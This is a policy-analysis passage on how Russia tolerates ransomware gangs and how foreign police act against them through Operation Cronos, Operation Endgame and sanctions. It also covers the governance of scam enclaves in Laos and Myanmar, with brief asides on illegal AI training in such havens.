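Recorded Future interprets this pattern as a policy, which it calls "controlled impunity". The company sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious and organised, though its analysts also monitor criminal forums directly. Its first *Dark Covenant* report, in 2021, described three kinds of link between criminals and the state: direct association, indirect affiliation and tacit agreement. The second, in 2023, argued that the invasion of Ukraine had deepened some of those links. The 2025 report claims that Russia has since moved from tolerating cybercriminals to managing them. According to the report, Moscow sacrifices money launderers and hosting companies when foreign pressure rises, but protects gangs that supply intelligence.

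Recorded Future documents arrests, seizures, forum posts and leaked messages, but it infers the motive behind the arrests. In the Cryptex case, it plausibly argues that investigators must have been watching the suspects earlier, because they could not have identified so many in several regions within a week. It then suggests that Moscow held the case back until foreign pressure made it useful, but the investigation might simply have been slow until foreign publicity forced a decision.

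One of its examples of leniency is also doubtful. It says Russia arrested REvil members in 2023 and gave them suspended sentences, but this does not match the court reports on the eight men arrested in 2022.

Few arrests could contradict the theory, either. On this theory, a gang that police leave alone must be useful, and a useful person they arrest, as at Aeza, must have become an embarrassment. Recorded Future acknowledges that it treats such events as indicators, not proof.

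### Policy, corruption or indifference

The Cryptex arrests make it hard to argue that Russia can't act against cybercriminals. It detained nearly 100 people within a week of a foreign operation, which shows that it has the means to pursue cybercriminals and controls the places where they live, but it is unwilling to pursue most of them.

Healey's scale rates attacks rather than countries, so one gang's attacks can fall into different categories. Most ransomware attacks from Russia are probably state-ignored. When officials warn a gang about police investigations, its attacks are closer to state-shaped, because the warnings are a form of support. The Bellingcat operation and Evil Corp's work against NATO allies would be state-ordered if the accounts are accurate.

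Corruption and indifference could explain most of this without any central policy. Officials take bribes, and their superiors care little about victims in other countries. Recorded Future thinks cybercriminals most likely pay the security services for protection. Some Conti members believed the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic while the police were on the Americans' side, which suggests Russian agencies did not share one policy. In April 2025 a member of the RansomHub gang accused a rival, Dragon Force, of attacking its systems and claimed that both gangs had contacts in the FSB. If that is true, the gangs look more like clients of separate patrons than parts of a managed system. Personal ties also played a part, since Benderskiy was protecting his son-in-law.

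Bribery is only part of the explanation. It gives officials no reason to ask for Bellingcat's files. It also doesn't explain why arrests followed an American appeal in one case and a Western seizure in another, unless someone senior could override any protection the suspects had bought. Russia's leaders have also had years to remove officials who protect gangs that foreign governments have publicly named.

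Corruption and indifference therefore explain the everyday safety of most gangs better than state policy does, though all three make the state complicit. Policy better explains the intelligence work and perhaps the timing of some arrests.

Whether corrupt officials or an intelligence service protected a group would matter more if the group were training an illegal AI model. Corrupt officials would have reason to shelter it only while the bribes were worth the trouble it caused them. An intelligence service might protect it even under heavy foreign pressure, because a frontier model would probably be worth far more to the state than the documents the ransomware group Conti stole.

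## What can outsiders do to criminals they cannot reach?

A ransomware gang in Russia depends on many things outside Russia. It rents servers abroad, takes money from foreign victims and works with partners in other countries, and its members sometimes travel. Foreign governments can act against all of these without Moscow's consent, though they usually need the consent of the country where the server, account or suspect is. A later section covers whether the more aggressive measures are lawful.

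### Seizing servers and money

Police who trace a gang's server can ask the authorities in the country where it is located to seize it. They may copy or monitor it first, because it can hold the gang's messages, stolen files and the keys that unlock victims' data. They can also take over the domain of a gang's website, so that visitors see a police notice.

Cryptocurrency is harder to seize because no bank can reverse a payment. But most cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators can follow a ransom from one address to the next. If the ransom reaches an exchange, which swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money, police can ask the exchange to freeze the account.

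A Russian exchange may ignore the request, so police also pursue the services that launder ransoms. In 2026 European authorities acted against AudiA6, a €336 million laundering service. They arrested suspects, took down servers and seized cryptocurrency at the same time, according to the inspector general of the FDIC, an American bank regulator. The timing matters because anyone who hears of a raid can move the money within minutes.

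### The operation against LockBit

LockBit, which rented its software to affiliates, was the world's most common ransomware in 2022, according to Akamai's *What is LockBit Ransomware?*. American prosecutors charged its leader with extorting at least $100 million, while the UK government estimated that LockBit extorted more than $1 billion in total.

Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, opened a case on LockBit in April 2022 at France's request, Holyrood reported. Britain's National Crime Agency led the task force, Operation Cronos, with the FBI and partners from nine other countries. The task force infiltrated LockBit's network and took control of it in February 2024.

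The authorities seized LockBit's source code, the website where it published stolen files and the control panels its affiliates used. They also seized the servers behind Stealbit, a tool for copying victims' data. Altogether, they took down 34 servers in eight countries, none of them Russia. They froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts, and police arrested one person in Poland and one in Ukraine.

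The police then used LockBit's website to expose its affiliates and its broken promises. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) describes this as an attack on LockBit's business model, which depended on affiliates trusting the group to keep them anonymous and victims trusting it to delete their data if they paid.

The seized records gave victims and affiliates reasons to distrust LockBit. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, LockBit did not routinely delete data after payment, and the decryption software it sold to victims sometimes failed. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and claimed to have expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed and built another 127 attacks. Up to 114 of the 194 affiliates had apparently never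 received a ransom, though they had paid thousands to join.

On 7 May 2024, Britain, the United States and Australia identified Dmitry Khoroshev as LockBit's leader, known online as LockBitSupp. He had once offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his identity. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reported that he lived in the Russian city of Voronezh and faced a 26-count American indictment. The United States offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. The National Crime Agency credits the Cronos investigation with identifying him but does not explain in its announcement how investigators did so.

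LockBit had its servers running again within days of the seizure. By May, the agency counted 69 active affiliates, down from 194, and said that average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. It also found that the gang had padded its new website with old victims and other gangs' attacks. But the agency was judging its own work after less than three months, and its comparison somewhat overstates the drop in affiliates, because 46 of the 194 had never built an attack.

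Later evidence supports the claim that LockBit declined seriously, at least for a while. It dropped out of the ten most active gangs in 2025, according to the security company NCC Group's figures in Techzine's *2025 was a new record year for ransomware*. Its internal data also leaked that April. Somebody left a message on its affiliate panel telling readers not to commit crimes, and Recorded Future thinks the rival gang Dragon Force may have been responsible.

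In December 2025 the gang announced more than 110 victims under a new name, LockBit 5.0. Only 48 of the claims were new, according to LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment LockBit met en scène son retour*. Judging by stolen files from some of those 48, the attacks took place between August and November, so LockBit had apparently delayed announcing them to make its return look more dramatic.

LockBit's return became more substantial in 2026. According to ITWeb's *Q1 2026 ransomware report*, it listed 163 victims in the first quarter, which put it back among the largest gangs. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) found that it listed 26 and 33 victims in two consecutive weeks of June, but only four to ten a week between early August and early September. All these figures are the gang's own unverified claims.

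RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a page that tracks the gang's website, showed the site online in August 2026. It still listed LockBitSupp as connected with the gang, and also listed Wazawaka, a hacker whom Russia arrested in November 2024. LockBit is therefore active but much diminished, and SC Media's claim that Cronos "successfully dismantled" it is too strong.

### Operation Endgame

Many gangs use other criminals' malware to get into a network. A loader, for example, infects a computer and then installs other malware, such as ransomware. Since May 2024, European and North American authorities have attacked these shared tools in several rounds of Operation Endgame, because disrupting one tool can affect several gangs.

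Fortune (2024) reported that police called the first round their biggest ever international operation against ransomware. The table's figures for May 2025 come from Cyber Daily's *Europol-led operation takes down 300 malicious servers worldwide* (2025), and those for June 2026 come from Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

| Round | Servers | Domains | Other results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
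| May 2024 | Over 100 | Over 2,000 | Four arrests, three in Ukraine and one in Armenia | Fortune |
| May 2025 | About 300 | 650 | 20 arrest warrants; €3.5 million in cryptocurrency | Cyber Daily |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 | Arrest of one main suspect in Greece | Eurojust |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 | Recovery of 27 million stolen data sets | Eurojust |

The seizure of the Cryptex exchange also belonged to the campaign. By May 2025 the authorities had seized €21.2 million altogether.

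The June 2026 round targeted malware tools that work together. SocGholish infected computers through fake browser updates, StealC collected passwords, and Amadey installed more malware. Eurojust reported no arrests in that round.

Server counts are a poor measure of lasting damage, because criminals can rent new servers. Lumma, a program that steals passwords, recovered within months. In May 2025 Microsoft and Europol took over more than 2,300 of its domains. Forum users then claimed that it was still on sale privately, and Recorded Future found that its sellers were openly advertising updates again by 29 August.

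The police running Endgame also try to make criminals distrust each other. They published videos about suspects, and forum users argued over which of their colleagues had informed. Some gangs now ask new affiliates for a deposit of about $5,000 and prefer people they already know. Recorded Future links this caution to Endgame, but it also blames scammers and incompetent recruits, who would have worried the gangs anyway.

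### Charges, rewards and sanctions

Prosecutors can keep an indictment secret and wait for the suspect to travel. Publishing it warns him to stay at home, but it also tells potential partners that police are watching him. A reward gives the people around him a reason to inform on him, but a tip can't make Russian police arrest him, so it may be useful only if he leaves the country.

Private researchers also name suspects. In November 2026, KrebsOnSecurity's *Who Runs the Ransomware Group Qilin?* (2026) identified the alleged leader of Qilin, currently the most active gang, as a 36-year-old man in St Petersburg. Messages from RAMP, a criminal forum that the FBI seized that January, connected the leader's current alias to an account name used on other forums years earlier. No law enforcement agency has confirmed the identification, according to Cybernews' *Cyber pros unmask Qilin ransomware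 administrator as St. Petersburg man*.

Being named does not necessarily end a criminal's career. Recorded Future found that several people named during Endgame still had their accounts on criminal forums.

Sanctions freeze a target's assets in the sanctioning country and forbid people there to do business with him. The US Treasury sanctioned Khoroshev for his role in developing and distributing the LockBit ransomware (*United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group*, 2024). Someone who keeps his money in Russia may lose little directly. But a victim who pays a sanctioned gang may be breaking the law, which makes the gang's brand less valuable, though the gang can respond by changing its name.

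Sanctions on hosting companies affect several gangs at once. Bulletproof hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. In 2025 the United States sanctioned three of these companies, Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Aeza soon moved some of its infrastructure to companies in Serbia and Britain, and continued to take payments through Russian systems. Another host, Stark Industries, moved some of its infrastructure to a Moscow company before it was sanctioned, probably because the press had reported that sanctions were coming. The Zservers website stayed online, though some criminals said the business was finished.

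Action against Cryptex had more effect. The United States sanctioned the exchange in the same month as the seizure. After Russia made its own arrests, some forum users hesitated to use similar services. The effect of the sanctions is difficult to separate from that of the seizure and arrests.

### Arrests abroad and prisoner exchanges

A suspect's protection usually ends at the border. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin in 2021, and an American court sentenced him to nine years in prison. He and his partners had made $93 million by trading on confidential information they hacked from corporate networks. In 2014, American agents in the Maldives detained Roman Seleznev, who stole and sold payment card data. Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik in 2017, and he later pleaded guilty in the United States to laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. More recently, Japan arrested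 an alleged Qilin member and extradited him to Germany, according to Cybernews.

Russia has recovered some of these people through prisoner exchanges. The United States released Klyushin and Seleznev in a multinational exchange in August 2024, and Vinnik in another in February 2025. Russia had opened its own case against Vinnik to stop his extradition to the United States, and dropped it when he came home.

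Recorded Future suggests that connections helped Klyushin, whose company had Kremlin contracts, and Seleznev, whose father was a member of the Russian parliament. An ordinary affiliate would have less reason to expect a rescue.

The prisoner exchanges cut punishments short, but by then Seleznev had spent ten years in custody, Vinnik more than seven and Klyushin more than three. The exchanges may still make well-connected hackers less afraid of arrest, and they give Moscow a reason to hold foreigners it can trade.

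Police get much better results where the host state helps. In November 2026, Ukrainian police and the FBI arrested four alleged members of a gang that posed as IT support staff and extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies (Markovic, 2026, *Ukraine arrests key members of ransomware gang that extorted $40.5 million*).

Two months earlier, police had seized the servers and cryptocurrency of KillSec, a gang led by a 16-year-old and responsible for about 1,000 attacks. They searched eight homes in Spain, Greece, Romania and Britain and apparently arrested three people, according to TechRadar's *Police take down dangerous KillSec ransomware gang*.

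### Military cyber operations

Military hackers can reach equipment that police cannot, because they can break into a server inside Russia without a Russian court's permission. They can then delete a gang's data, lock out its administrators or disconnect the computers it has infected.

Governments keep most of these operations secret, so there is little public evidence of how well they work. In autumn 2020, US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot's network of infected computers. Any damage was temporary, and the related Conti gang attacked Ireland's health service the following year.

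More governments are preparing to act this way. In May 2025 Japan passed a law that lets its authorities infiltrate and disable hostile servers before an attack begins. But a military operation produces no arrests, and it may destroy evidence that prosecutors need or damage an innocent company's systems on the same server.

### Lower payments and more victims

The usual estimates of ransom payments come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Its first figure for each year is too low because it later finds more of the gangs' addresses. The table combines Chainalysis's figures with two separate counts of attacks. The Chainalysis figures are as reported by The Hacker News' *Ransomware Extortion* (2025), The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

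| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72% | 4,400 |
| 2024 | $892 million (first estimate $813 million) | 64% | 4,634 |
| 2025 | $820 million (may reach $900 million) | 28% | 7,874 |

The attack counts for 2023 and 2024 come from *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025), and the count for 2025 comes from NCC Group. Because the sources differ, the jump in 2025 looks too large. NCC Group itself reported a 50% increase, which implies about 5,250 attacks in 2024.

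Ransomware payments clearly fell in 2024. Chainalysis estimates that they fell again in 2025, but that further fall may disappear when it revises its estimate. Its rival TRM Labs estimates that payments held steady at around $850 million in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

The number of victims can rise while total payments fall if enough victims refuse to pay. If the 2025 figures are right, attacks rose by half and the share of victims paying fell by more than half, so about a third fewer victims paid. Total payments fell by only 8%, so the average payment must have risen by about 40%. The median payment rose much more, from about $12,700 to almost $60,000.

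The victim counts may also be misleading. They depend largely on the websites where gangs post stolen data, and gangs have most reason to post victims who refuse to pay. If they posted only those victims, a fall in the paying share from 64% to 28% would double the postings without any additional attacks. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* acknowledges that some gangs also repost old victims or copy them from rivals. These false postings make the share of victims who pay look lower than it is.

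Police action probably explains part of the fall in ransom payments in 2024. Payments dropped from $492 million in the first half of the year to $321 million in the second, after two of the largest gangs had collapsed. Operation Cronos had damaged LockBit, and newcomers often chose smaller victims, who paid less. But the other gang, BlackCat, collapsed after its operators stole their affiliates' money.

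Victims had also become better at recovering without the criminals' help. Companies had improved their backups and their ability to detect intruders, and regulators discouraged payment. Many victims had learned that gangs do not reliably delete stolen data. Evidence from LockBit's servers supported this, so Cronos may have reduced payments to other gangs too.

In August 2024 a gang called Hunters International complained on its website that far fewer victims were paying. It blamed both publicity and governments that would not let victims pay. It also stopped encrypting files and instead only stole them.

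Governments can further discourage ransom payments without Russia's help. Since May 2025, Australia has required companies with annual revenue above A$3 million to report any ransom payment within 72 hours. Britain has proposed banning payments by public bodies. Neither measure was in force in 2024, so neither can explain that year's fall in payments.

Some of the fall may also be a return to normal after an exceptional year. The 2023 total was a record, and the 2025 total is only somewhat below those of 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. The market has also split into more small gangs, and analysts may not yet recognise their cryptocurrency addresses.

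Harm can stay high even when ransom payments fall. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times what all the gangs tracked by Chainalysis received that year. In the first quarter of 2026, gangs listed 2,122 victims, the second-highest first-quarter total on record.

### Raising costs, removing people and moving the crime

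Cronos is the best evidence that outsiders can raise criminals' costs, because it damaged LockBit's reputation, which the gang could not restore as quickly as its servers. Seizing money and disrupting exchanges also make the business less profitable. Endgame's effect on costs is less certain. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 to $440, so one of the gangs' main supplies became cheaper despite the police campaign.

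Only arrests remove people from the gangs, and they require help from a country where the suspect can be found. An indictment or reward may lead to an arrest but does little by itself to someone who stays in Russia. Prisoner exchanges return a few valuable suspects early, but arrests are limited more by the fact that most gang members never need to leave Russia.

Sanctions on hosts and seizures of rented servers have mostly moved the crime elsewhere. Affiliates can also change gangs easily. When RansomHub went offline in April 2025, some of its members probably joined Qilin, whose number of victims had almost doubled since February. LockBit's leaked software has helped other criminals start new brands. The gangs still lose time and trust when they are displaced, but this does little to protect future victims.

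A group training an illegal AI model would have its most expensive equipment inside the haven, where foreign courts could not seize it as they seized LockBit's servers. But its researchers would be much harder to replace than ransomware affiliates. If they travelled abroad, arresting them might therefore do more damage to the project than arrests have done to ransomware.

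## Who governs the casino enclaves and special economic zones?

A scam compound occupies land, unlike a ransomware crew, which can work from ordinary flats. Whoever controls the compound's land decides whether police can enter, and in parts of Laos and Myanmar that is a company or a militia.

### How an investor comes to govern land

The Mekong region has more than 90 special economic zones, according to The Jakarta Post's *'Las Vegas in Laos'* (2025). An investor begins to govern a zone when it takes on work that a state normally does.

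An enclave usually starts with a lease or concession that lasts for decades. The investor builds the roads, housing and water supply and rents space to other businesses, so every tenant depends on it. It hires guards, who control the gates and deal with crime inside. Outside police then need the investor's permission to enter. Officials or a local armed group receive rent, shares or bribes, which give them a reason to keep other authorities away.

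Criminal investors need what International Crisis Group's *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023) calls "predictable insecurity". The police must be unable to enter, but the buildings must be safe from fighting. In Myanmar, both conditions hold in areas controlled by militias allied with the army or by rebel groups with lasting ceasefires.

### The Golden Triangle zone in Laos

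From 2001, Zhao Wei, a Chinese veteran of Macau's casino industry, ran casinos in Mongla, a town in Myanmar on the Chinese border. An ethnic armed group controls the town. His customers were Chinese gamblers avoiding the ban at home. In 2005, a casino there held several Chinese citizens for ransom over gambling debts. China closed the border crossing and cut off the town's electricity, and the casinos shut. According to International Crisis Group, this is probably why Zhao moved to Laos.

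Zhao's Hong Kong company, Kings Romans Group, began building on the Lao bank of the Mekong in 2007. It holds a 99-year lease, and Zhao chairs the zone. The zone covers 10,000 hectares, but 7,000 are forested hills and a nature reserve, which is probably why the state newspaper Vientiane Times gives the size as 3,000.

The Lao government owns a stake in the project, which early reports put at 20%. Some sources say the stake rose in 2010, when the government gave the project more land and made it a special economic zone. Others say it rose by 10% when Laos approved an airport for the zone, so the current figure is uncertain.

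Researchers from International Crisis Group spent two days in the zone in March 2023. They found schools, hospitals, more than twenty hotels and dozens of high-rise office buildings. Nearly all businesses wanted payment in Chinese yuan rather than Lao kip. A private police force, modelled on China's, enforced the law, and Lao police reportedly needed permission to enter.

Residents pointed out several buildings where they said scammers worked or had worked. Most had no visible security, reportedly because the workers were there willingly and for pay. But one compound of four towers had barred windows, razor wire and a single guarded entrance, and residents said people inside were captives.

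The United States had sanctioned Zhao, his wife, two associates and three companies in January 2018. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions the Zhao Wei Transnational Criminal Organization* (2018) accuses the network of drug trafficking, money laundering, child prostitution and wildlife trafficking, much of it through the casino. It also alleges that Zhao has "de facto control" of the zone and engages in extensive bribery. The sanctions did not cover Lao state banks or other Lao entities, partly because Washington feared pushing Laos closer to China.

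Laos continued to honour Zhao in December 2024, when a provincial governor gave him a development medal at a ceremony inside the zone, according to The Diplomat's *Laos Bestows National Development Award on Sanctioned Chinese 'Crime Boss'* (2024). The governor praised him for providing about 1.3 billion kip, or roughly $60,000.

The zone itself was worth far more to the government. Kings Romans claimed to have invested $2 billion in it, more than a tenth of Lao GDP. The foreign currency it attracted probably helped Laos service its large external debt. Poverty also fell more steeply after 2013 in Bokeo, the surrounding province, than in any other Lao province, though residents complained of more crime, drug use and inequality.

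Laos has since taken back some control. In March 2023 the Ministry of Public Security put the zone's police unit under its direct supervision and gave the unit authority to operate independently. By February 2026, officials had recorded nearly 2,800 arrests in the zone, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Arrests Nearly 2,800 Suspects in Golden Triangle Zone Since 2023* (2026). Beijing had pressed the Laotian government and the zone's managers to act because trafficked workers had become a diplomatic problem.

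The scams may not have stopped, however. In December 2025, inspectors visited 475 buildings in the zone and found nothing illegal, only weeks after the authorities offered a reward for information about fraud. The criminals might have left, or somebody might have warned them. *Laos Cybercrime Crackdown Nets Over 6500 Scammers* (Kim, 2026) reports that police arrested over 6,500 people across Laos in the first nine months of 2026. In November 2026, *Laos Cracksdown on Golden Triangle Scam Hubs* (Srisuk, 2026) reported that the zone's economy was reviving. The cause could be ordinary tourism or the return of old tenants.

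### Shwe Kokko and KK Park in Myanmar

A militia controlled Shwe Kokko, on the Thai border, long before the investor arrived. The Karen National Union (KNU), an ethnic rebel group, lost its nearby stronghold in 1995. Control of the area then passed to the militia now led by Saw Chit Thu, according to *Gambling Away Our Lands*, a briefing paper on the project. The militia came from a faction that had split from the KNU, and in 2010 it became a Border Guard Force under the army.

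Border Guard Forces are only partly within the army's chain of command. They include some army personnel, who are seldom actively involved. The army does not fund the units, but lets them carry weapons and run businesses in return for keeping its enemies out.

The Karen force partnered with Yatai International Holding Group, the Hong Kong company of the Chinese-born businessman She Zhijiang. They began taking land for a "new city" in early 2017. That November, the head of the Karen State government said the government had approved a first phase of 60 acres, according to The Irrawaddy's *BGF Plans Large City Expansion Project in Karen State* (2017).

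The state government knew little about what followed. A state minister who made a surprise visit in 2019 reported construction only inside the approved area and about 100 Chinese workers, all there legally. Journalists who toured the site that July with a militia escort saw construction well outside the approved area and at least several hundred Chinese workers, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Shwe Kokko*.

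The army tried to restrain the militia, fearing that it would become too rich and well armed to control. By January 2021 the two were in open dispute over the militia's businesses. In February the army seized power, and the armed resistance that followed stretched the army's forces across the country. Frontier Myanmar's *With conflict escalating, Karen BGF gets back to business* reports that the militia helped the army fight the KNU and apparently received permission to resume business in return.

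In April 2024 resistance forces captured Myawaddy, the border town south of Shwe Kokko. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, the militia played a major role in returning the town to the army and reportedly has more than 10,000 troops. Because the army needed the militia's help to hold the town, it was unlikely to close the militia's main source of income.

The militia had renamed itself the Karen National Army a month earlier to distance itself from the military government. The two were still cooperating that September, according to *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's May 2025 announcement of sanctions on the militia, Saw Chit Thu and two of his sons. The Treasury accused the militia of leasing land to criminal groups, selling them utilities and guarding their compounds. Survivors of KK Park, another compound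 in the same township, said the guards wore the militia's insignia.

A militia spokesman told CNI News (2025) that the militia had only rented out land and took no profit from the scams. He compared it to a landlord whose tenant commits an offence. But rent is still income from the site, and the militia has thousands of soldiers, so it can find out what its tenants are doing.

The militia's rivals may have profited too. The Irrawaddy's *Contracts Reveal KNU Involvement in Notorious Myanmar Scam Center* (2024) describes a land lease and other contracts that link KNU leaders to KK Park. If the documents are genuine, groups on both sides of the civil war have had an interest in the compounds.

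The militia has also acted as if it could close the scam centres. In May 2024 it ordered the foreigners running them to leave by the end of October, according to Karen News' *BGF Militia leader Instructs Foreign Scammers to Leave their Myawaddy Shwe Kokko* (2024). Later, under Thai and Chinese pressure, it ordered crackdowns that freed thousands of people, but most informed observers doubted that it meant to end the business, according to The Diplomat (2025). In September 2025 the United States sanctioned nine more targets, including She, over operations in Shwe Kokko, and still described the town as a scam hub under the militia's protection.

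China had no direct leverage over Shwe Kokko, so it worked through Thailand. Thai police arrested She Zhijiang at Beijing's request in 2022. He argued that he was no longer a Chinese citizen, but a Thai court rejected this and ordered his extradition to China in May 2023. He appealed. The scams at Shwe Kokko continued for years after his arrest, so they evidently did not depend on him.

### What the enclaves need from outside

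The compounds need a steady supply of workers. The Week's *Pig-butchering* cites a UN report that put the industry's workforce at no fewer than 300,000 people from 66 countries, about three quarters of them in the Mekong region. Many arrive through cities such as Bangkok. Shwe Kokko is easy to reach because it is a few kilometres from a Thai airport and people can cross the border without passing immigration.

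Building materials are harder to move unnoticed. A city of high-rises needs far more cement and steel than smugglers could carry in small boats, so its builders need a road or port where officials let the cargo through. In 2020, a Kings Romans subsidiary reportedly paid the Lao government $50 million for a majority stake in a port project a few kilometres upriver from the Golden Triangle zone.

The criminals must also turn their income into money they can spend. At the Kings Romans casino, International Crisis Group saw several million-dollar cash transactions, with the banknotes in shopping bags or holdalls. Online scammers often collect cryptocurrency and need a firm to launder it. The US Treasury called one such firm, Cambodia's Huione Group, a "critical node" for laundering.

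A compound can get its electricity, fuel and internet access from a neighbouring country. In early 2025 Thailand began restricting all three to several places in Myanmar, according to The Thaiger's *Myanmar police arrest 83 Thais in border hotel scam raid*. A compound that loses its power line can run on generators if it can still get fuel. Restricting fuel as well made generators more expensive to run, though smugglers could still bring fuel across an open river border.

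Satellite internet is an easier substitute, because a dish needs no cable and is small enough to smuggle. Myanmar's military reported seizing 101 routers for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, during raids on Shwe Kokko in November 2025. It also reported seizing nearly 2,900 computers and more than 21,700 phones, according to OpIndia's *Myanmar military blows up online scam centres in Myawaddy* (2025). With about one router for every 29 computers, satellites could have carried much of the traffic, though the figures do not show how many routers were in use.

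Scammers were still working at Shwe Kokko most of a year after Thailand's restrictions began. China's closure of Mongla in 2005 probably worked better because it cut off gamblers as well as electricity. Scam compounds don't need their victims to visit. An AI training site would not need visitors either, but it would need much more electricity than a scam compound's laptops, and generators would be a poorer substitute for grid power.

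### Raids, demolitions and new sites

In late 2025, the army and allied Karen groups raided KK Park and began demolishing it. By 23 November they had destroyed 217 of its 635 buildings, according to the military. Kenh14's *Toàn bộ 635 công trình phục vụ lừa đảo, cờ bạc* relays state media's January 2026 claim that all 635 were gone, but also reports that only 121 of the 425 buildings in the largest section were completely destroyed and that more demolition was to come.

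At Shwe Kokko, the military inspected more than 300 buildings and identified 77 as scam sites. The militia agreed to the demolitions, and the military named none of the operators, according to Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026). By 6 July the military claimed to have destroyed 69 of the buildings.

Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* reports one resident's claim that the demolition crews avoided active sites and chose riverside buildings that had long been empty. Residents' accounts are hard to check, but by the military's own figures, most of the buildings it inspected were never due for demolition.

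The militia has apparently helped its tenants move. Villagers in Hlaingbwe Township, farther inside Karen State, described a large new site in Saw Chit Thu's home village, where Chinese nationals directed construction and militia troops kept outsiders away. People who had left Shwe Kokko were already living there, according to Karen News' *Buildings suspected of telecom scam use under construction in Hlaingbwe* (2026).

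In September 2026 the militia was providing daily armed escorts for scam operators leaving Shwe Kokko, according to Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*. If these reports are right, the militia protects scam operators as well as renting them property.

Other operators have spread to smaller sites. In October 2026 troops in eastern Shan State arrested 99 Chinese suspects in a remote tin-roofed building with two Starlink receivers, according to Chiang Rai Times' *Myanmar Military Takes Down Chinese Scam Call Center*. An expert quoted in Hindustan Times' *US sanctions Myanmar armed group leader over scam links* said the Three Pagodas Pass area, farther south on the Thai border, has become a "major expansion area". That November, Washington sanctioned two leaders of another Karen militia, one of whom was responsible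 for security in the Three Pagodas Pass area.

Myawaddy also still had scam compounds. On 27 November 2026 the army raided three of them and detained more than 150 workers, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026). Thai forces caught another 41 people who had fled across the river.

### Who is responsible when the state is not in control?

Laos signed away control of the zone but kept some power over it. The government chose the investor, kept a share of the business and allowed the zone to expand, and it sent in its own police when China pressed hard enough. A lease may promise an investor low taxes and freedom in planning, but it does not normally require a government to tolerate fraud and forced labour. Complicity therefore explains the government's conduct before 2023 better than an inability to act does.

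Myanmar is harder to judge. Its army could not just order Saw Chit Thu out, because it might lose Myawaddy in a fight with his militia. But the army helped create this weakness by letting the militia support itself through business, and it became more dependent on the militia after choosing to carry out a coup. Critics also say the military has a financial interest in the scams, in which case more troops alone would not solve the problem.

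The table applies the earlier test of will, means and control to each authority. The entries are inferences from the evidence above.

| Authority and place | Will | Means | Control of the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lao government, Golden Triangle zone, before March 2023 | Weak | Probably adequate | Largely in Zhao's hands |
| Lao government, Golden Triangle zone, since March 2023 | Stronger, under Chinese pressure | Adequate for mass arrests | Partly regained |
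| Myanmar's army, Shwe Kokko, before the 2021 coup | Mixed | Probably adequate | Partial |
| Myanmar's army, Shwe Kokko, since the coup | Mixed, under Chinese pressure | Stretched by civil war | Depends on the militia |
| Karen militia, Shwe Kokko | Weak | Adequate | Yes |

The militia is most directly responsible at Shwe Kokko, because it controls the territory and has apparently protected the business. But it is not a state, so outsiders who want a government to answer for the scams have to deal with an army that cannot easily give the militia orders.

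Analysts disagree about how to respond. International Crisis Group recommends shared intelligence, joint police operations and better local government. The Diplomat's *Evictions and Evasions* (2024) argues that traditional methods will not work against crimes that states help to commit. The second argument is persuasive where officials profit, because they could pass shared intelligence to the suspects. But the arrests in the Golden Triangle zone show that even a government with a stake in an enclave may cooperate if a powerful neighbour insists.

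Neighbouring countries also bear some responsibility. Thailand could restrict fuel, electricity and internet access in 2025 only because these had been crossing its border. China has considerable influence over Laos and several armed groups in Myanmar, but it has mostly acted when crimes threatened its own interests and ignored many others.

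## How were the Kokang scam enclaves shut down?

China has used its influence in Myanmar most forcefully in Kokang, a largely ethnic Chinese district of Shan State on the Chinese border. Kokang's scam compounds emptied between October 2023 and January 2024, as a rebel army drove out the militia that protected them. China had spent months asking Myanmar's military junta to act against the compounds. When the junta did not act, China appears to have let the rebels advance.

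### The families and their militia

The families who ran Kokang owed their position to Myanmar's army. Until 2009, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), founded in 1989 by the former communist commander Peng Jiasheng, controlled the district. When the MNDAA refused the army's order to become a Border Guard Force, the kind of militia that later controlled Shwe Kokko, the army overran Kokang. The army then made a deal with Peng's former deputy, Bai Suocheng, who set up a Border Guard Force there, according to the United States Institute of Peace analysis *Myanmar Regional Crime Webs Enjoy Post-Coup Resurgence*. Peng's son rebuilt the MNDAA and set out to take Kokang back.

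Bai's family shared power with several others. Accounts usually refer to four families but disagree on which four. According to The Irrawaddy, Peng's son named the Bais, the Weis and two Liu families. USIP's *The Myanmar Army’s Criminal Alliance* (2022) lists a Li family instead of the second Liu family. The Ming family, which ran one of the largest scam compounds, rose later.

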